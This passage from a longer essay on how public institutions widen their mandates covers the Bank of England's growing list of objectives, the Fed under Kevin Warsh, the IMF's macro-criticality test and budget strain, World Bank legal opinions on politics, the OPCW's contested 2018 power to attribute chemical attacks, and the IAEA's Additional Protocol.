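| Financial Policy (statutory since 2013) | Financial stability; then the government's economic policy | The same strategy, plus competitiveness, competition and innovation, climate change and energy security, and home ownership; the Monetary Policy Committee's actions |
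| Prudential Regulation (created by a 2016 act) | Soundness of banks and insurers; protection of policyholders; then competition; then international competitiveness and growth | About 31 matters |
| Financial Market Infrastructure (created by a 2023 act) | Financial stability; then innovation | Regulatory principles, including environmental targets |

That raises the number of objectives from two to ten, or to eight if repeated objectives are counted once. The matters in the last column are weaker: a committee must "have regard" to them while it pursues its objectives, but is not expected to achieve them. Some are in statutes. Others come from letters that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sends to the Bank, every year in the case of the Monetary Policy Committee. Parliament created the letters in 1998 but does not vote on their contents. The figure of 31 came from David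 Roberts, who chaired the Bank's board. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, spoke of 31 falling to 25.

The Lords committee, which included the former governor Mervyn King, gave three reasons for asking the Treasury to shorten the list. A long list makes it harder to put price and financial stability first, draws the Bank into the government's wider agenda, and raises the chance that two aims will conflict. The committee did not ask for the removal of any statutory objective. It also worried that Parliament's scrutiny had not grown along with the Bank, and recommended a full parliamentary review every five years.

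Witnesses disagreed about whether the additions had done harm. Chris Giles, economics editor of the *Financial Times*, found it hard to name an interest rate decision that rested on the secondary objective, and concluded that the objective was redundant. Ricardo Reis, an economist at the London School of Economics, saw "no smoking gun evidence" of distraction. Donald Kohn, who had spent ten years on the Financial Policy Committee, had never sensed that it was being steered away from its main task. Their testimony can support either side, since an objective with no effect does no harm but also serves no purpose. The testimony also applies more to interest rates than to the rest of the Bank's work. The Bank had tilted its corporate bond purchases toward greener companies, and in 2021 it tested how the largest banks and insurers would cope with thirty years of climate change.

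The clearer drawback was the time required. Bailey told the committee that staff and policymakers have to spend time on every item on the list, even though he reads each one in light of the primary objective. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, made a similar point about senior officials who give speeches on other subjects.

The Bank's headcount rose from 1,904 in 2010 to 5,239 in 2023, and its number of deputy governors rose from one before the 1998 Act to four. Much of this growth came when bank supervision returned to the Bank, and has little to do with climate or home ownership.

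Howard Davies, another former deputy governor, suspected that politicians hand such subjects to the central bank because they find them too difficult politically. In Liu's interviews, by contrast, officials sought new work and governments followed. Ministers had their own reason to give the Bank of England these subjects, because adding an item to a letter lets a government show concern for a problem without spending money or passing a law.

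The Treasury has since changed the list more than it has shortened it. Its next letters were published on November 22, 2023, five days before the committee's report. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, used them to give less weight to climate change, the addition witnesses had mentioned most. Rachel Reeves, then in opposition, promised in a lecture the following March to reverse this, and she restored the emphasis in her letters of November 2024, after becoming Chancellor. Part of an independent institution's instructions had changed twice in a year along party lines, which supports the committee's concern about politics better than most of the testimony did.

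### What the research literature can and cannot show

If central banks had drifted toward social and environmental questions, the change might show up in research. Șimandan and Păun (2026), in *Central Banking Research Is Increasingly Directed to Environment, Inequality, Gender, and Race*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for titles and keywords that combined "central bank" or "monetary policy" with words such as "climate", "inequality", "gender" or "racial". They left out abstracts, which had brought in too many irrelevant papers, and removed false matches by hand, including the mathematical term "variational inequality". This left 1,308 publications, compared with 24,153 on central banking as a whole since 2000.

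Publications per year on the four themes rose from 12 in 2007 to 68 in 2020 and 273 in 2025. This was a nearly 23-fold increase, compared with 3.9-fold for publications on central banking in general. The four themes' share of the field rose from roughly 2 percent to 12.7 percent. Most of the increase came from environmental topics, which went from 1.0 percent of the field in 2014 to 8.1 percent in 2025, while inequality went from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. The shares for gender and race remained small.

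The growth is mostly in what academics write about central banks. Only 205 of the 1,308 publications, or 15.7 percent, had an author at a central bank or an international financial institution, a category that includes the World Bank and development banks. That share was 13.9 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025, so publications by these authors grew roughly as fast as the rest. Șimandan and Păun interpret the affiliations as a sign of a wider intellectual trend that central banks may be reinforcing. Their count also includes papers that argue against the new topics, such as green monetary policy.

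Their keyword search is more useful for the question of mandates. Only 21 of the publications had "mandate" in their keywords or title, and only eight had cost-benefit analysis as a keyword. Such a search misses papers that discuss a subject without tagging it, but the numbers are low for a literature about widening the work of public institutions.

Șimandan and Păun also describe how a central bank can take on a new task under a loosely worded statute, without any amendment. Under its statute, the Bank of Japan is to contribute to "the sound development of the national economy". In 2021 it began offering cheap loans to financial institutions that fund climate projects, which supporters defend by arguing that sound development includes sustainable development. The same argument is harder to make for the Fed because, unlike the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, it has no statutory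 duty to support the government's general economic policy.

### Overreach or repair

The view that central banks have overreached has become US government policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it out in a 2025 essay, *The Fed's New "Gain-of-Function" Monetary Policy*, whose title compares bond buying to risky experiments on viruses. He argued that the purchases had enriched people who already owned assets and had blurred the line between the central bank and the elected government. He also thought the Fed's role as a bank regulator, which Dodd-Frank had enlarged, conflicted with its responsibility for monetary policy. He wanted an independent review of the entire Fed and wanted other agencies to take over more bank supervision.

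Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, makes a similar argument. He was on its board in 2008 and voted for the emergency measures. In his statement to senators, printed in full in *Inside Kevin Warsh's opening statement* (Pringle, 2026), he called the Fed's part in the crisis indispensable. But he said that in the years afterward the Fed was tempted to stretch its role "to the very edge of, if not beyond, the Fed's statutory responsibilities". He said it should "stay in its lane" and not act as a general-purpose agency.

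Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, defended the wider mandates in a March 2026 speech. Before 2008, central banks had concentrated on inflation and underrated the danger of a financial collapse. Taylor said that societies learned of this danger "through harsh experience" and then gave central banks new duties and tools, which he called "welcome developments". He argued that a mandate should be strong but flexible enough to be changed in light of such lessons.

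Warsh and Taylor both approve of what central banks did in the 2008 crisis. In September 2008, nobody in Washington except the Federal Reserve had both the legal power and the money to keep AIG open for another day. Once the emergency is over, Warsh wants central banks to stop using their crisis tools, while Taylor wants them to have permanent duties, with proper tools and committees to carry them out.

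Taylor also cited the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a policymaker needs at least as many instruments as targets, which offers a way to judge whether a new duty is sound. One interest rate, for example, generally cannot meet two independent goals. By this test, creating the Financial Policy Committee was sound because the new objective came with its own committee and powers over the financial system. Asking the Monetary Policy Committee to support net zero fails the test because its main instrument has little effect on emissions. Taylor did not apply the rule to climate himself, and his speech dealt only with monetary and financial stability. Ana Carolina Garriga of the University of Essex similarly warned the Lords committee that several objectives without a clear ranking may require opposite uses of one instrument.

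Taylor argued against reading even a narrow mandate too literally. With help from Bank of England staff, he simulated a policymaker who had perfect foresight from 2020 and cared only about inflation. The Bank's interest rate would have climbed above 10 percent in 2023, twice its actual peak, and caused a recession as deep as the one after 2008 and longer. Inflation would still have peaked above 7 percent. The result depends on the model, and Taylor was not a neutral judge, since he had long wanted lower rates than most of his colleagues. Still, the exercise gives a reason for the Bank's remit to state explicitly, as it has since a 2013 revision, that officials may bring inflation down more slowly after a large shock.

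Warsh told senators that the Fed's independence is greatest in monetary policy and that its officials do not deserve the same deference on bank regulation, public money or international finance. He promised to work with the administration on those subjects. An institution accused of exceeding its mandate may therefore shrink, or it may stay the same size but answer more directly to the president.

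### Taking duties away

Governments can remove duties they have added, and New Zealand removed one within six years. Its Reserve Bank was the first central bank to adopt a simple inflation target, and a 1989 law gave its monetary policy one objective, stable prices. In 2018 a Labour-led government added support for maximum sustainable employment, first by an agreement with the governor and then by amending the law. In 2021, as the Lords report notes, the bank also had to start taking house prices into account. A National-led government took office in late 2023 and had Parliament repeal the employment objective that December, arguing that a single goal would focus the bank on inflation.

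It is hard to find decisions that the employment objective changed. In 2020 both goals justified lower interest rates, and in 2022, with high inflation and a shortage of workers, both justified higher ones. The episode shows that an ordinary majority can easily add or remove an objective when the charter is a statute. A treaty among a hundred states would be much harder to amend in either direction.

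In a new Riksbank Act, in force since January 2023, Sweden's parliament added to the central bank's duties while limiting how it can carry them out. The old law had left the Riksbank wide discretion over its methods. The new one ranks price stability first, requires every measure to be proportionate to its purpose, and sets conditions for buying securities. The bank must now also take production and employment into account as long as price stability does not suffer, and it has new responsibilities for the supply of cash and for keeping payments going in a crisis or war. Counting the bank's objectives would therefore show that its mandate grew, but not that its discretion shrank.

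The Fed has retreated from some work without any change in law. It joined an international network of central banks on climate risk in December 2020 and left in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. That October it withdrew its climate guidance for large banks. Liu found a similar pattern in hiring at development organizations, where climate work shrank after the 2016 election.

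Warsh promised a much larger retreat. He took office on May 22, 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (2026) reports his view that the Fed had strayed from its mandate in recent years. Three years earlier he had told the Lords committee that a central bank's balance sheet should be no bigger than monetary policy requires. In June he appointed five task forces, on communications, the balance sheet, economic data, inflation, and productivity and jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Warsh Forms Task Force on Fed’s $6.7 Trillion Balance Sheet* (2026) quotes him as asking the balance sheet group to "review the benefits and risks of the current ample reserves regime". The Federal Reserve also lists "institutional implications" as part of that group's work, which would include the boundary with the Treasury.

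Warsh's record so far is strongest on the core task. In September the Fed's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. Ferguson (2026), in *Can Kevin Warsh Change the Federal Reserve?*, notes that this was the first increase since 2023 and that Trump immediately protested in public. Warsh has also cut back on forward guidance, the practice of telling markets in advance where interest rates are likely to go. A chairman can do much of this alone by saying less. In *In Our Time*, a speech at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Warsh (2026) recalled that he and his colleagues had made forward guidance a regular practice during the 2008 crisis, and he thought it had "overstayed its welcome".

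On the day Warsh announced the task forces, the committee reaffirmed its policy of keeping reserves ample, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026), and the Fed was still buying short-term government debt to maintain them. Its holdings rose from about $6.7 trillion then to about $6.8 trillion in October. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said that unconventional policies should be used "sparingly, if at all" outside genuine crises, but the next chairman could drop that principle, since Warsh only stated it in a speech and neither section 13(3) nor section 14 has changed. Warsh expects the task force's recommendations to reach the committee early in 2027, and said in October that its work was unlikely to have a material effect on policy for now.

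## How the IMF and the World Bank widened their work from within

Parliament widened the Bank of England's mandate by changing the law, but the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank has expanded mostly without amendments to their charters. Forty-four governments drew up both charters in 1944 at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and reviews the economic policies of its 191 members, while the World Bank lends for development. Neither charter mentions climate change, corruption or gender, but both institutions have worked on all three because their managers, lawyers and boards came to interpret the charters more broadly.

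The voting rules make it easier for the IMF to widen its work from within than to amend its charter, the Articles of Agreement. An amendment needs the consent of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block an amendment alone. Most everyday decisions need only a majority of the votes cast in the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member governments. The board also settles disputes over what the Articles mean. A member can appeal to the governors, who are mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, but not to an outside court.

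### A test that almost any subject can pass

Under the Articles, the IMF must "exercise firm surveillance over the exchange rate policies of members". In practice, its staff visit most countries every year and report on the whole economy. Under a 2012 board decision, they always examine exchange rate, monetary, fiscal and financial-sector policies. They may examine any other policy only if it significantly influences the country's present or prospective stability, domestic or external. IMF staff call a subject that meets this condition *macro-critical*.

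Child care shows how far the test reaches. The supply of child care affects how many parents take paid jobs. Those jobs affect output and tax revenue, which affects whether the government can service its debt, and a debt crisis is plainly a matter of stability. Economists can estimate every link in this chain. The test lists no excluded subjects, gives no numerical threshold for "significantly", and sets no time limit on "prospective". Over fifty years, birth rates, schools and the sea level would qualify in many countries.

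The macro-criticality test works better for choosing which countries' reports should cover a subject than for limiting the subjects the IMF takes up. Storm damage can wreck the budget of a small Caribbean island but hardly affect that of a large inland economy, so staff can reasonably cover climate in one report and omit it from the other. But staff make this judgment themselves, and once a subject has proved macro-critical somewhere, the IMF needs experts in it.

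During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF attached long lists of conditions to its loans, and Indonesia's included ending a monopoly in the clove trade. Guidelines adopted in 2002 tried to limit conditions mainly to measures critical to a program's goals. In its surveillance of member countries' economies, however, the IMF now uses similar wording to cover more subjects. An AI testing body would face the same problem if its charter covered "any matter with a significant effect on safety", since chip supply, working hours at AI companies and election law could all qualify.

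### How five strategies reached the board

Between 2018 and 2022 the board endorsed strategies for five subjects beyond the four core policies.

| Strategy | Endorsed | Link to economic stability | Extra yearly budget, as requested and approved in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 2018 | Corruption drains tax revenue and wastes public investment | No separate line |
| Social spending | 2019 | Pensions, health and schools take up much of the budget | No separate line |
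| Digital money | 2021 | New currencies can weaken a central bank's control | $20 million; $14 million |
| Climate change | 2021 | Disasters and the move away from fossil fuels affect budgets and trade | $36 million; $27 million |
| Gender | 2022 | More women in paid work raises output | $7 million; $2 million (with other work on inclusion) |

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office works independently of IMF management. In *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), it reconstructed how these strategies came about and assessed whether the process was inclusive (meaning that all directors could shape the result), transparent, comprehensive and coherent.

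Decisions typically took several years and passed through five phases. The first was consultation and reflection, in which the Managing Director, the head of the IMF, played the central part. Small groups of staff also mattered and had begun the early work on corruption. The second phase set the strategic direction, mainly through short-term documents such as the Managing Director's twice-yearly Global Policy Agenda and the communiqué of the ministerial committee that advises the IMF. All five subjects appeared in the agenda before they appeared in the communiqué, and none originated with the board.

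The board had the most influence in the third phase, when staff brought it research, pilot projects and draft proposals. It held 20 informal and 8 formal meetings on the five strategies. In the fourth phase staff put the strategies into practice, sometimes with a guidance note, and had some freedom to settle its details. The last phase was review, in which the board fully reviewed the governance strategy in 2023 but set no date for a full review of the other four.

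The order of the documents is good evidence that management took the initiative, though it doesn't prove that members were passive. Groups such as the G7 and G20 had called on the IMF to take up some of these subjects, and a Managing Director who talks to governments constantly may write down what they have already asked for. The evaluators' interviews suggest that some governments had more influence than others. Staff met privately with only some directors, and several options seemed to have been ruled out before the full board met. Most directors thought that the Managing Director and some members with large voting shares had largely driven the choices.

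Because the members' representatives endorsed each strategy, the strategies count as delegated expansion. The research and pilots that came before them are harder to classify. By the time the board voted, staff had often spent years on a subject, and rejecting the strategy would have meant stopping work already under way.

### More subjects on the same budget

The board endorsed the five strategies without deciding how much money to give them. Budget decisions came later, under a rule that held spending flat after inflation for almost a decade. The IMF spent $1,389 million in the 2003 financial year and $1,376 million in 2023, both in 2024 dollars. Staff numbers rose by 8.6 percent, from 2,902 to 3,152, partly because a 2010 change reclassified long-term contract workers as staff.

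The IMF therefore had to cover the new work through savings, transfers and overtime. It aimed to keep professional staff's overtime to 10 percent or less, but all five of its regional departments exceeded that target every year from 2012 to 2023. Overtime averaged 17 percent in the department that oversees strategy and policy. Senior staff in many departments averaged more than 20 percent after the pandemic began.

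Ending old work would have relieved the pressure. Every medium-term budget since 2012 had described efforts to streamline activities and close them where possible, and two large exercises freed about 4 percent of the budget a year. But the evaluators found that substantial cuts had "proved elusive". Members disagreed about which work mattered least, and each activity had governments that wanted to keep it. The IMF can therefore add a subject more easily than it can drop one, because adding requires a majority that finds the subject useful, while dropping requires members to agree on which subject should go.

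In 2021 IMF management asked for a permanent budget increase of 9.1 percent, or $110 million. Directors who held a majority of the votes thought this was too much, and the board approved 6 percent, or $73 million. Climate work received a quarter less than its strategy had called for, and digital money work a third less. The board had formally widened the scope of the staff's work but withheld some of the money for it, so staff had to scale back strategies that the IMF had already published.

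The IMF's timekeeping system did not systematically record which policy area staff worked on, so nobody could say exactly how much time the new subjects took. Budget documents suggested a small share, while interviews and a staff survey suggested a larger one, sometimes at the expense of core work. The survey alone is weak evidence because only 17.8 percent of staff answered, and those under the most strain may have been the most likely to reply. But the heads of country teams separately told the evaluators that the number of topics they had to cover was hurting the quality of their reports.

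The evaluators described the problem as a trilemma between scope, resources and *traction*, the influence that the IMF's advice has on governments. If scope grows and resources don't, the advice gets thinner and governments listen to it less. The IMF had already recognized much of this during a strategy exercise that began in 2004, when it noted that new tasks had pulled it in too many directions, but interest faded after the Managing Director left in 2007 and the financial crisis began.

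### What the evaluators asked for

The office recommended a better decision process, so that the board could compare new subjects with one another and with existing work; better data on what the work costs; clearer guidance for staff on covering newer subjects in country reports; and a board-approved statement of principles for working with other organizations. Its press release, *IEO Releases Evaluation of The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), reports that directors broadly supported all four recommendations.

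The Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, was more guarded in her *Statement by the Managing Director on the IEO Evaluation* (2024). She supported the thrust of the recommendations but worried about their cost, workload and a loss of agility. Her worry about agility is reasonable, since making every new subject wait for a full strategic review would have slowed the IMF in a crisis. But none of the five strategies was an emergency measure, and each had taken years to prepare.

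Management was supposed to have a plan ready by the end of 2024. Staff finished the *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the IEO Evaluation* (2025) in March 2025. The plan left how country reports should treat newer subjects to a general review of surveillance in 2026.

The evaluators found that the scope of the IMF's work was consistent with its legal framework. *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), the record of the board's discussion, reports that directors welcomed this finding. But it is little evidence that the mandate is narrow, because the framework includes the macro-critical test, and it would be hard to find a subject of public policy that fails that test.

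### The World Bank's lawyers and the ban on politics

The World Bank's charter looks much stricter. It forbids the Bank to interfere in a member's political affairs or let a government's political character influence its decisions, and states that "only economic considerations shall be relevant". The Bank's General Counsel, its chief lawyer, advises on what these rules allow.

In 1989 a World Bank study of sub-Saharan Africa attributed much of the region's economic trouble to a "crisis of governance". If that was right, loans for roads and ports would keep failing until governments changed how they ran their countries, which seemed a political matter. Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's General Counsel from 1983 to 1998, responded with a legal memorandum in December 1990. It treated the management of a country's resources, including its civil service, its budget and laws that officials actually apply,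 as an economic matter the Bank could address, but excluded the choice of rulers and the form of government.

Shihata also set limits. Staff could not take sides in party politics or act for donor countries that wanted to change a borrower's political direction. They could consider a political event only for its economic effects, which had to be clear and substantial.

The Bank justified work on the rule of law with the same argument, since businesses invest less where courts don't enforce contracts. In 1992 the Bank lent Venezuela money to modernize its courts. It took longer to address corruption. James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president in 1995, later recalled that the General Counsel had warned him not to use the "C-word". He called corruption a cancer in a 1996 speech anyway, and the Bank has since treated it as an obstacle to development. In 2006 a later General Counsel, Roberto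 Dañino, concluded that the Bank could, and sometimes should, take human rights into account. In 2012 another General Counsel, Anne-Marie Leroy, found that the Bank could work with police, prosecutors and prisons if the work had a sound development purpose.

These opinions left the charter's text unchanged but turned its ban on political subjects into a rule about the Bank's reasons for acting, so the Bank may work on a prison if it can show an economic purpose. The lawyers who wrote them worked for the institution whose powers they were defining. The opinions were not formal board rulings, and Dañino's successor read Dañino's opinion as allowing, but not requiring, the Bank to consider human rights.

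Shihata's limits still had some force, because the Bank does not make loans conditional on elections. When governments wanted a development bank that did consider democracy, they founded the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, whose 1990 charter says that it is to work in countries committed to multiparty democracy. The World Bank came closest to its limit in 2023, when it stopped new loans to Uganda over a law that imposes long prison terms, and in some cases death, for homosexual acts. It defended the decision partly as a way to protect people from exclusion from its projects, which is an economic consideration only if "economic" is defined broadly. It resumed lending in 2025.

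### Creep or push

Liu's evidence from job postings and interviews supports the view that the growth was the work of ambitious officials. The sociologist Sarah Babb and Ariel Buira, a former IMF executive director, disputed that view in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion* (2005). They traced the growth in the conditions attached to IMF loans largely to pressure from powerful members, above all the United States. They called this *mission push*, to distinguish it from an institution's own drift.

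In October 2022 the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, called on the World Bank to draw up a plan to do more about global problems such as climate change. A year later the Bank added the words "on a livable planet" to its mission of ending poverty. Governments at the Bank's ministerial committee had backed the change but did not amend the charter.

Push also helps explain the IMF's defence that members wanted the work. In 2024 directors agreed that both the core and newer subjects reflected members' needs. When the evaluation office examined climate work two years later, the IMF's *Summing Up of the Executive Board Discussion* reported that most directors again asked for continued support, while "a few" thought the work might have crowded out core work. Georgieva's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2026) welcomed the finding that the work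 had been of high value to members.

The defence makes a strong case that the work was useful, but a weaker one that anyone chose it over other work. A director can sincerely say that climate advice helps members, but the board seldom faced the question of which existing work to give up for it, partly because it lacked the cost data. Members also have very different interests. An island state that needs help with storm damage and a large shareholder with a political program may both support a climate strategy, but only the large shareholder can do much to start or stop one.

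### The demand to go back to basics

American criticism of the IMF's widening work came from both parties. Jay Shambaugh, the Treasury's senior official for international affairs under President Biden, urged the IMF in 2023 to put its core work first. Scott Bessent went much further in an April 2025 speech to bankers in Washington. He said that mission creep had pushed the IMF and World Bank off course and that the IMF spent disproportionate time and money on climate, gender and social issues.

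The gap in the IMF's time records makes that claim impossible to check properly. In 2021 the IMF approved $43 million a year for climate, digital money, and gender and inclusion, about 3 percent of its budget. That share is small, but it leaves out any extra work staff absorbed through overtime. The neglect of exchange rates also began before the five strategies. OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026), a commentary from a London think tank on central banking, dates the IMF's failure on this subject to the early 2000s.

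The IMF has since shifted its emphasis through a series of reviews. In December 2025, directors wanted guidance on long-term spending pressures to follow the principles of "macro-criticality and selectivity" (Business Report, 2025). Selectivity, the newer constraint, can rule out a subject that is macro-critical but not worth the staff time. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes that the next step, the surveillance review, followed criticism from the IMF's largest shareholder. Its subjects ranged from exchange rates to AI and climate. In September 2026 the board also finished a review of loan conditions. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era* (2026) attacked the result for favoring large early spending cuts, which the charity saw as a return to the policies that first made the IMF unpopular,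 though it welcomed the board's recognition that programs should take account of who bears the cost.

Bessent gave the IMF partial credit that October. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) quotes him saying it was "making progress at getting back to basics". He added that new priorities should mean less lower-value work, such as lending through the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, a fund created in 2022 largely for climate and pandemic risks. The evaluators had also found that the IMF kept adding work without ending any, although they did not single out the trust. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the World Bank's planned end of lending to China "an important milestone".

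He also wanted the IMF to do more on one subject, the role of "non-market policies" in trade imbalances, and warned that it risked "being sidelined" if it kept quiet. Such policies can include cheap state credit and protection for favored industries, and some of them fall outside exchange rate, monetary, fiscal and financial-sector policy. To examine those, IMF staff would have to show that they significantly affect stability, the same test that applied to climate and gender.

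## How technical bodies moved from measuring to judging

The IMF and the World Bank deal with economies, and almost any subject affects an economy somewhere. The staff of bodies chartered only to establish facts, such as whether a soil sample contains a nerve agent, also come under pressure to decide what follows from those facts, even though such a charter looks easier to keep narrow.

A public laboratory that tests drinking water for lead, for example, might report a reading of 12 micrograms per litre to a mayor who wants to know whether to close the school taps. The mayor can't decide from the number alone, and may have nobody else to ask because the laboratory employs the only people in the region who understand the readings. If the legal limit is 10 micrograms, the chemists also accuse the water company of an offence by publishing that reading, even if they decline to comment on it.

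### Naming who used chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 member states. Each member has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties. A 41-member Executive Council handles business between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. From 2014 the Secretariat's Fact-Finding Mission investigated reported gas attacks in Syria. Its mandate allowed it to report whether someone had used sarin or chlorine, but not who had used them.

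In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian government forces for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked its renewal in November 2017, while several important cases were still open. OPCW inspectors went on confirming attacks that nobody had the authority to attribute. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) quotes Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, calling this a "major gap". In May 2018 Üzümcü suggested that the OPCW might take on the job itself.

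Eleven governments, led by Britain, asked for a special session of the Conference, and a third of the members backed the request. On June 27, 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, lists Russia, Syria, China, India, Iran and South Africa among the opponents. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), affirms that perpetrators anywhere should be identified. Outside Syria, however, it only lets the Director-General lend experts to a government that is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help.

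### The legal dispute

In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), the Russian Foreign Ministry made two legal arguments. The first was that the Convention gives no part of the OPCW a mandate to attribute responsibility, so members could add one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. The second was that attribution is one of the coercive powers that only the Security Council holds.

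The measure passed because it was put to a vote as an ordinary decision rather than an amendment. An ordinary decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members that vote for or against, so 82 out of 106 was enough. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so either Russia or Syria could have blocked one.

Supporters relied on the Convention's broad clauses. The Conference may take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to the Convention" and must promote the treaty's purpose, and the Secretariat carries out functions that the Conference delegates to it. Supporters also had a more specific clause in the treaty's Verification Annex, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision closely follows this wording, so supporters could present the new power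 as a fuller use of an existing one.

The lawyer Orakhelashvili (2020) concluded in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that the decision was ultra vires, meaning beyond the Conference's legal powers. He did not accept Russia's broadest claim, since finding out who is responsible is not in itself enforcement. His main objection was that the Convention has the Secretariat pass doubts about compliance up to the member governments, while the Conference had passed the question back down to the Secretariat. He also argued that verification concerns the weapons a state possesses, not how it behaves in a conflict. That argument is weaker, because one part of the Verification Annex is devoted to investigations of alleged use.

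His practical objections are stronger. The members gave the Secretariat what he called a "blank cheque", without deciding what would happen if they thought one of its findings was wrong. The Security Council had also ordered Syria to give the Joint Investigative Mechanism access, which the OPCW has no power to do.

The case is hard to classify because no court has ruled on the dispute. If two-thirds of the voting members can extend the OPCW's tasks, the 2018 decision was delegated expansion. If only an amendment can do so, the Conference had no authority to approve the expansion, and it was mandate creep despite the large majority in favor. Either way, an auditor who compared the treaty's wording before and after 2018 would find no change.

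### Budgets, sanctions and a limit that held

The opponents next targeted the funding. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for a budget that included the new work, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all 41 members. The full Conference then passed the budget by 99 to 27. According to the Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*, it was the first budget vote in the OPCW's history. Russia and its allies tried again to block the budget in 2019 and lost by 106 to 19. Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe* explained that blocking it could have left the whole agency unable to operate.

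Opposition to the budgets then shrank. The two-year budget of 2021 passed with 12 votes against (The Trench, *OPCW*), and the next one passed with 8 against (OPCW 2023 conference report). In November 2025 the members adopted the 2026–2027 budget without a vote, although Russia dissociated itself (OPCW, *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). The attempt to deny the new function funding failed, but for at least five years the OPCW could not pass its budgets by consensus.

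The new Investigation and Identification Team issued its first findings in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that the Secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

Member governments still decided on punishment. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. In November 2023 they voted 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, for measures that included restricting chemical exports to Syria. Members seem to have been more reluctant to punish Syria repeatedly than to pay for the investigators. After Bashar al-Assad fell in 2024, the new Syrian government cooperated, and in July 2026 the Executive Council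 restored the country's rights by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

Russia has lost its seat on the Executive Council. It missed re-election by one vote in 2023, according to TASS, and UNN (2026), a Ukrainian news agency, reported Russia's fourth defeat in a row in November 2026. The invasion of Ukraine is probably a bigger reason for these defeats than the dispute over attribution.

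The OPCW's power to attribute attacks has remained limited to Syria. In 2024 and 2025 its experts found CS, a riot-control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the front line in Ukraine, but they did not name the user. When delegations raised attribution in November 2025, Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, read his own mandate narrowly. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he explained that a general power to attribute attacks had been "out of the question" in 2018 and that any extension beyond Syria was for the members to decide case by case. Liu's interviews suggest that an agency head would seek the larger role, but Arias may have judged that another fight over legality would harm the agency more than the new power would help it.

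### Atomic inspectors and the consent of each state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar gap in the 1990s and closed much of it by asking each state to agree. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs. For two decades, governments declared their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compared the records with what they found at the declared sites.

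After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. The accounts Iraq gave the IAEA had balanced because Iraq left the secret work out of them.

IAEA staff then drew up reforms and sorted them by legal basis. Existing agreements allowed some measures, such as taking swab samples in places that inspectors could enter, and the agency began using these in 1995. The rest needed new authority, so the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, approved a model text known as the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that brings the protocol into force must report much more, including its uranium mines and manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors visit places beyond its declared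 facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice.

Each government decides whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have done so. Because no state takes on the new duties without agreeing to them, the protocol has avoided the kind of dispute that followed the OPCW's vote. But a government with something to hide can refuse. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2016 and stopped in 2021, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt stayed out for decades.

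The protocol also changed the kind of conclusion inspectors draw. For states that have it in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, meaning inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material anywhere. That takes more judgment than checking an inventory. When IAEA staff later began planning inspections around an assessment of each state as a whole, Russia and some other members complained that the Secretariat had developed the approach without their approval. The Director General had to explain the approach to the Board in reports in 2013 and 2014.

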